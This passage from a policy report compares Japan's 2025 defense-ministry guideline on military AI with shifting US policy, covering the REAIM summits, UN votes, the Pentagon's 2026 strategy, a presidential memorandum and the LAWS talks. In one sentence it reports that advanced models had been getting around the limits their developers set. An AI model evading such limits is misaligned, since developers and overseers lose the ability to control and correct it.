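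The evidence on whether the Pentagon still maintains the toolkit is mixed. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced the toolkit on 14 November 2023 and promised to update it continually. Budget text reproduced by HigherGov, a site that tracks US government contracting, lists several pilots and validation exercises planned for fiscal years 2025 and 2026. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) records that the Pentagon moved the office under its head of research and engineering in August 2025 to drive the adoption of AI. In 2026 CDAO was still promising systems that are "secure and responsible", but neither that promise nor the earlier budget plan proves that anyone has updated the toolkit this year. If maintenance has lapsed, the effect on Japan may be small, since most of the tools are open-source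 and do not depend on the Pentagon.

### Projects that began before June 2025

The Guideline does not automatically apply to work that was already under way when the ministry published it. The ministry considers how to handle each such project individually, based on the Guideline's intent and how far the work has progressed. These projects include the joint research with the United States, which the two ministries began in December 2023. That project could no longer be reviewed "before the project commences". The Guideline also has no special provisions for software that Japan develops with another country.

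Japan's own "AI for UAV" research is in the same position. The ministry's *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025) lists it as an example of AI-equipped defense research, running from fiscal year 2022 to 2027. The second joint project, on runtime assurance, was due to start in the first half of 2025, which could be before or after the cutoff date.

The drone for the next fighter is a new project. Officials told the August 2025 panel that they would spend about 5.3 billion yen on it in fiscal year 2026 and work on the concept design until the end of fiscal year 2027. They were also exchanging views with the United States and exploring joint research with other countries. If software from the joint research project were used in the drone, the ministry would have good reason to review that software with the rest of the design, whatever it had decided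 about the research.

### Independence, disclosure and revision

The Japan Times raised two concerns about the Guideline. Ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, which makes objectivity difficult, and the reviews depend on how much companies reveal about AI data they regard as intellectual property.

Under the ministry's Guideline, reviewers separate from the project office assess high-risk systems. They can seek opinions from outside experts on the technology "as necessary", but the Guideline does not require them to follow the advice or publish their conclusions. It also doesn't specify whether the legal experts come from outside the ministry. Low-risk systems get no independent check.

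Disclosure may be the harder problem. B-4 requires the methods, data and algorithms behind a system to be clear enough for later verification, so a company that withheld its training data would probably have trouble passing. The Guideline does not specify what happens if the company refuses. ATLA could require disclosure in its contracts. Its August 2026 tender calls for a transparent system architecture, but the published scoring criteria have no separate item for access to training data.

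The ministry calls the Guideline a living document, and the published text is labelled version 1. A factsheet compiled after December 2025 by Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, lists the Guideline but mentions no revision. In April 2026 an advisory body recommended that the ministry apply the Guideline thoroughly and improve it with experience from actual operations. The Defense Science and Technology Board's *防衛科学技術委員会レポート（AI）* (2026), which does not represent official policy, described Japan's rules for AI in defense equipment as having only just begun. It also called for faster work on the fighter's drones, because the United States had already flown its own.

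The pressure for speed has grown since then. In September 2026 the ministry concluded from the war between Iran and the US-Israeli side that Japan's forces must not fall behind the pace of American decision-making, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). It planned to reflect this in the revision of Japan's three main security documents, due by the end of the year. This pressure could most easily change A-2, because that requirement rests on policy and the ministry has said it will consider revising it if international discussions produce ideas Japan wants to adopt. The ministry cannot relax A-1 by updating a guideline, because A-1 rests on law.

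## Do the two governments still agree on norms for military AI?

Japan and the United States still have similar expectations for their own military AI: it should be tested, humans should be accountable for it, and there should be a way to keep it under control. They no longer agree on whether governments should develop such norms together. Since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States has stopped backing several international efforts it had led or supported, while Japan has continued to back them. The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are a partial exception, because both governments still take part and neither has publicly pressed for a treaty.

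### The three REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) so that governments could discuss the subject with companies, researchers and campaigners. Each of the three summits produced a non-binding document. Japan endorsed all three documents, but the United States endorsed only the first two.

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | Japan | United States |
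|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 on Spain's later list | Yes | No |

The Call to Action was the most general. It invited governments to write national strategies and principles for military AI and to share good practice. Even China endorsed it, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS.

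The Blueprint that REAIM (2024) issued in Seoul has 20 points. Under it, humans remain responsible for what military AI does, and armed forces should keep an appropriate degree of human involvement, including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". People who rely on an AI's output should be able to understand and trace it. Governments also committed to further talks on testing, oversight and training. Sixty-one states supported the Blueprint, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024).

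The Blueprint calls human control crucial in decisions about using nuclear weapons. China objected mainly to that language, as Just Security explains, and did not support the text. The United States supported it, ten months after publishing a version of its own declaration that had no such clause.

The organisers accepted that the Blueprint gave armed forces little help in putting its principles into practice, and they meant the third document to fill that gap. In Pathways to Action, REAIM invites states to do the following, among other things:

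- conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons;
- test systems for defined uses, and make testing part of procurement;
- keep audit trails, with a way to report incidents;
- set out clear chains of command, so that individuals answer for operations;
- name a national contact, such as a chief responsible AI officer;
- share information about policies and methods of legal review where national security allows.

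Japan's 2025 Guideline already covers some of this for research and development, including legal review, testing and records. The new document drops the nuclear clause, but China still did not sign it.

When the summit closed on 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present had endorsed Pathways to Action, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 by 26 February. An undated list from the Spanish foreign ministry, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names. The list includes Japan but not the United States, and it does not show when Japan joined.

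Several people at the summit told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Neither explanation is specific to the United States, which had given fuller reasons at the UN a few months earlier.

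### The American vote at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had supported the previous year's resolution on the same subject but voted against this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

The new text committed states to very little. Its main decision, according to Bruun and colleagues, was to hold three days of informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026. The United States objected to what the text might lead to. Explaining an earlier vote in October, in a statement quoted by Just Security, it warned of "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". It argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

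Japan probably voted for the resolution. Bruun and colleagues name every state that voted against it or abstained, and Japan is not among them. Japan may not have voted at all, but only 16 of the UN's 193 members didn't. By the same reasoning, Japan probably also voted for a separate resolution on LAWS, which the Assembly adopted that day by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted against that one too, although it had supported its 2024 predecessor.

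### The Pentagon's strategy and the presidential memorandum

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is mostly about speed. The six-page strategy includes seven "pace-setting projects", according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). One of them, Swarm Forge, is meant to discover, test and scale up new ways of using AI in combat.

The strategy gave the Pentagon's head of research and engineering 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts such a clause can't hold the armed forces to a stricter standard than the law. In February the AI company Anthropic tried to keep the Pentagon from using its Claude model to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary Hegseth said that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI and declared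 the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that the dispute was in court by September.

The strategy also changes what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. In the Political Declaration, responsible use meant measures such as legal review, training and safeguards against failure. The strategy uses the phrase only in a subtitle favoring "Hard-Nosed Realism" over "Utopian Idealism". The passage below it, as quoted by Defense One, is about diversity policy and models with "ideological 'tuning'".

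In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that brought back some of those subjects. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* says deployed systems must be "robust, steerable, controllable" and preserve clear lines of accountability under the chain of command. The memorandum also orders an updated directive on autonomy in weapon systems and a yearly review of key guidance. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum that the White House says burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

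Klare reads the memorandum as a turn towards caution, partly because advanced models had been getting around the limits their developers set. He quotes its call for "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" to assure qualities such as reliability and interoperability. Japan's Guideline has similar requirements for prototypes. But the quoted passage lists only technical qualities. A drone could have all of them and still carry out an unlawful attack, so the testing requirement does not replace a legal review.

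The administration argues that the United States must innovate faster than its competitors because it is in a race, primarily with China. The White House adds that AI can protect troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. The administration's sovereignty argument is about who is accountable for the use of force. The fact sheet traces authority over soldiers back to the voters, who elect the president commanding them. On this view, neither a UN body nor a software company has a comparable claim to decide how American forces use AI.

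The critics mostly doubt that the law alone is a sufficient standard. Just Security calls "any lawful use" relatively unspecific and concludes that the administration has no interest in building international norms. Defense One says the January strategy could cause confusion because it neither repeats nor cancels an earlier preference for meaningful human control. Commanders could interpret that preference differently or ignore it. The June memorandum partly addresses this criticism by making commanders accountable, but the fact sheet does not specify how much a person must decide before a weapon fires.

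Governments can develop military AI quickly and still restrain its use. Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters in A Coruña that the pace of Russian and Chinese work made it urgent both to develop military AI and to keep working on its responsible use. Japan's defense ministry is similarly under pressure to move faster but has kept its review procedure.

### Japan's position in the LAWS talks

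Japan is closer to the United States in the LAWS talks than its record on REAIM suggests, partly because it wants the talks to cover a fairly narrow group of weapons. These are weapons that can identify possible targets, select one and engage it without human intervention.

India and Singapore also want all three functions in the description. According to Bruun and colleagues, these states argue that a weapon has to identify an object before it can select it, and that identification is essential for telling soldiers from civilians. They warn that if the description leaves out identification, the talks might extend to guided missiles and other weapons outside the group's mandate. Most other states, including Britain and New Zealand, replied that selecting a target already involves identifying it. They feared that listing identification separately would exclude weapons that ought to be covered.

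Japan's preferred wording prevailed. The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). In another automatic UN transcript, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explains shortly before the wording's adoption that it refers to what a system is capable of, whatever its designers intended it for.

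The chair also distinguished between two kinds of order, which matters for drones that accompany a fighter. If a pilot picks out a formation of four enemy aircraft and sends a drone to attack it, the pilot has determined the group of targets, which appears to put the drone outside the description. If the pilot instead tells the drone to attack any enemy fighter in an area, the drone decides which aircraft to engage and fits the description. Because the test is capability, a drone that can choose its own targets might count as a LAWS even when its pilot chooses them. This application to drones is an inference, and the description would not by itself prohibit either kind of drone.

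The two governments also hold similar views of the existing law. In 2025 the United States argued that human control and judgment are useful guidance for complying with humanitarian law but not legal requirements. Austria and Pakistan considered them implicit requirements. Japan's 2024 working paper argues for human involvement on practical grounds, which is closer to the American view.

Japan's other priority is to keep the talks within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where every decision needs consensus. Its working paper *General exchange of views* (2025) calls for effective rules that balance security and humanitarian considerations in an "extremely severe security environment". On 7 September 2026, Ambassador Tomiko Ichikawa said Japan prefers the convention because it has 128 parties, "including major players", and Japan wants "rules that can command consensus"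 (*Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, 2026). She called the expert group's report a "remarkable outcome", although American and Russian representatives had reportedly removed safeguards from the draft.

The case for consensus is that a treaty without the main military powers would not restrain the countries most likely to build these weapons. The drawback is that any one of those powers can block or weaken the rules. Japan has not always insisted that the major powers take part. In November 2025 it held the presidency of the convention banning anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the UN and which the United States never joined. Japan's preference for the CCW is therefore specific to these weapons, and its security worries probably explain some of it.

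### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to continue talks and "elaborate" an international instrument on LAWS over two years. A group of experts will report back in 2028. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The talks should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation.

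States have not settled whether the instrument will be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it favorably or unfavorably. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

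Russia was the main obstacle, blocking formal negotiations all week and keeping out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR and Politico reports cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two EU diplomats told Politico that Japan, Britain, South Korea, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules alongside the United States.

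The claim about Japan comes from two unnamed diplomats, but it fits what Japan has done in public. Neither Japan nor the United States was among the 42 parties that declared themselves ready to move towards negotiations in September 2025. A year later, Ichikawa promised that Japan would spare no effort in formulating "universal rules", but did not call for them to be legally binding. None of this shows that Japan would reject a binding text if the major powers accepted it, or that it shared the American wish for five more years of talks.

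### A split over forums or over substance

The two governments disagree mostly over the forums where norms are discussed. Four months after Pathways to Action, the president ordered testing, controllability and clear accountability, which suggests that Washington had not rejected the document's content. The United States also voted against a UN resolution whose main effect was a three-day discussion, citing fear of international control. It has stayed in the LAWS talks, where it can block any decision it dislikes.

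The choice of forum still affects the substance. A government that takes part in REAIM has to explain its practice to others and hear their objections. The same was true of the declaration's meetings, which have reportedly stopped. The June memorandum binds only American agencies, and a later president can replace it, as Trump replaced Biden's. Japan can change its Guideline too, but it has also made promises to other governments, and breaking those would hurt it politically.

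Even if the United States returned to every forum, the two governments would still differ on lethal weapons with no human involvement. Japan rules them out as a matter of policy, going beyond what the law requires. The United States has not excluded them. It does not regard human control as a legal requirement, and the January strategy directs American officials to contract for any use the law allows. The two countries could still end up with the same aircraft, because American commanders may well want a person involved.

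### What it could mean for joint research

Neither government has publicly linked these disagreements to the joint research project, so any effects on it can only be inferred. The project is based on an arrangement between the two defense ministries and does not depend on American support for REAIM or a UN resolution. Testing should be the easiest subject to settle, because both governments want evidence that a system is reliable and stays under control. Engineers could agree on shared trials of the drone software before the governments agree on a treaty.

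Later use of the software could be harder to agree on. Suppose the two teams write a program that assigns drones to targets, and the Japanese version waits for the pilot's approval. American forces could remove that step and use the program in a weapon that Japan's policy would not let its own ministry develop. The Guideline would not prevent this, because it governs Japanese projects. An agreed restriction on use could, but the announcements do not disclose whether the project arrangement contains one. Such a restriction might also conflict with the Pentagon's insistence that it be allowed any lawful use, although that policy concerns purchases of AI services.

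The June memorandum could complicate maintenance as well. As the White House describes it, agencies must ensure that no company or other body can disable, weaken or alter an AI system that American forces rely on without prior approval. The rule seems aimed at suppliers, but read broadly, it could also apply to Japanese engineers who wanted to change shared code that American units already use. Japan would presumably want the same protection for its own aircraft.

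The updated American directive on autonomy in weapons could matter more than either of the 2026 documents. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Japan's reviewers also look for an appropriate level of human judgment. If the new directive keeps that requirement, Japanese and American teams can design to a common standard, although they would still have to agree on what is appropriate when a drone loses contact with its pilot. If the requirement is dropped, Japan would have to negotiate the pilot's role in each project.
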